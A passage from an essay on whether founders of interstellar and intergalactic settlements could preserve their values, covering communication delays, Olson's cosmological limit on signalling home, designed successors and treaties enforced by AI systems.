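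Selection also needs variation, and the post accepts that an early enough lock-in would stop selection within a civilization, leaving only competition between civilizations. Faithful copying would therefore protect the founders' values as long as nearly every copy was accurate and loyal probes dealt with the rest. But if settled stars are easy to defend, the loyal probes would have to act before a variant had time to fortify its own stars.

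### Governing across light years

A home government could do little to help. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) examines how physics would limit a state's authority over missions to other stars. Even at the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, a government would wait more than eight years for a reply to an order, and a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years to arrive. *Far coordination*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a civilization spread over several planets might be able to police its members, but one spread over many stars could not. It also raises the worry that distant settlers' values could change so much that we would find them monstrous.

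The four religious colonies all gave way to a government that needed at most a few years to enforce its orders. A settlement around another star would be much safer from its home government. That would help it keep its own values, whether or not those were still the founders' values.

Between galaxies, physics sets an absolute limit. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so light that leaves our galaxy now will never reach anything that is currently more than about 16.6 billion light years away. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats this distance as a budget. Ships that travel at a fraction v of the speed of light to a galaxy at distance R use up R/v of it, because light could have gone that far during the trip. A message home uses another R. The colony can therefore signal home only if

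R/v + R ≤ 16.6 billion light years.

Ships travelling at a fraction v of the speed of light can eventually reach 16.6v billion light years from home. The colonies able to signal home lie within 1/(1 + v) times that distance, so they occupy 1/(1 + v)³ of the final volume.

| Net expansion speed, as a share of light speed | Volume that can never signal home |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% |
| 0.26 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70% |
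| Almost 1 | Almost 87.5% |

Olson assumes a steady speed and no alien civilization in the way. The founders' government could send instructions after the ships, since light would overtake them, but it could never learn whether the colonies had obeyed or even existed. Colonies in nearer galaxies could reply. Those in NGC 300, about 6 million light years away, could exchange roughly 2,770 messages with our galaxy before the expansion of the universe cut them off, and each message would take at least 6 million years to arrive.

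Olson points out that a civilization concerned only with its home galaxy would gain nothing from colonies beyond this limit and would presumably stop there. Expansion could continue if each newly settled galaxy had its own reason to settle the next, even if those reasons changed along the way. The founders could therefore start a vast civilization that eventually shared none of their aims.

MacAskill's idea of designed successors suggests that founders don't need to govern settlers whose values they chose before departure, just as a regime doesn't need to watch citizens designed to support it. Finnveden and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to space. If every expedition has stable values, separated settlements can keep the original values without communicating. If two settlements later met and found that they pursued the same goal by different methods, they could resolve the difference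 by a procedure fixed before they left.

The founders could also send enforcement with the settlers. Because an aggressor would be hard to punish across such distances, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes putting superintelligent surveillance aboard every probe. The founders would still need to keep the surveillance system's own goals from drifting.

More cautious founders could settle only a few neighbouring stars, which would be enough to outlast the Sun, and messages between them would take only a few years. Or they could send machines that only gathered material and energy and brought them home. This would waste much of what the machines collected, but it would create no distant society whose values could change. Either choice would leave most of the galaxy available to others.

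### One lock-in or many?

If founders can build values into an expedition before it departs, differences among expeditions could last as long as their settlements do. A single power that sent out every expedition with the same goals could lock in those goals across all the settlements without an interstellar government. If several powers sent expeditions, each could lock in its own values around its own stars.

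Rival powers might still agree on some common rules. MacAskill suggests that two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI to uphold it, if each could check the other's systems. If they did this before any expeditions left, the settlers might take the treaty with them, even if they disagreed about much else.

A single founding could also lead to many settlements locking in different values. An institution might become stable only gradually, as in MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity. If probes left while their goals could still drift, and each settlement later learned to copy its values without error, each would preserve whatever values it held by then. Founders would do better to wait until copying was reliable before sending probes, but those with rivals might lose the nearest stars by waiting.
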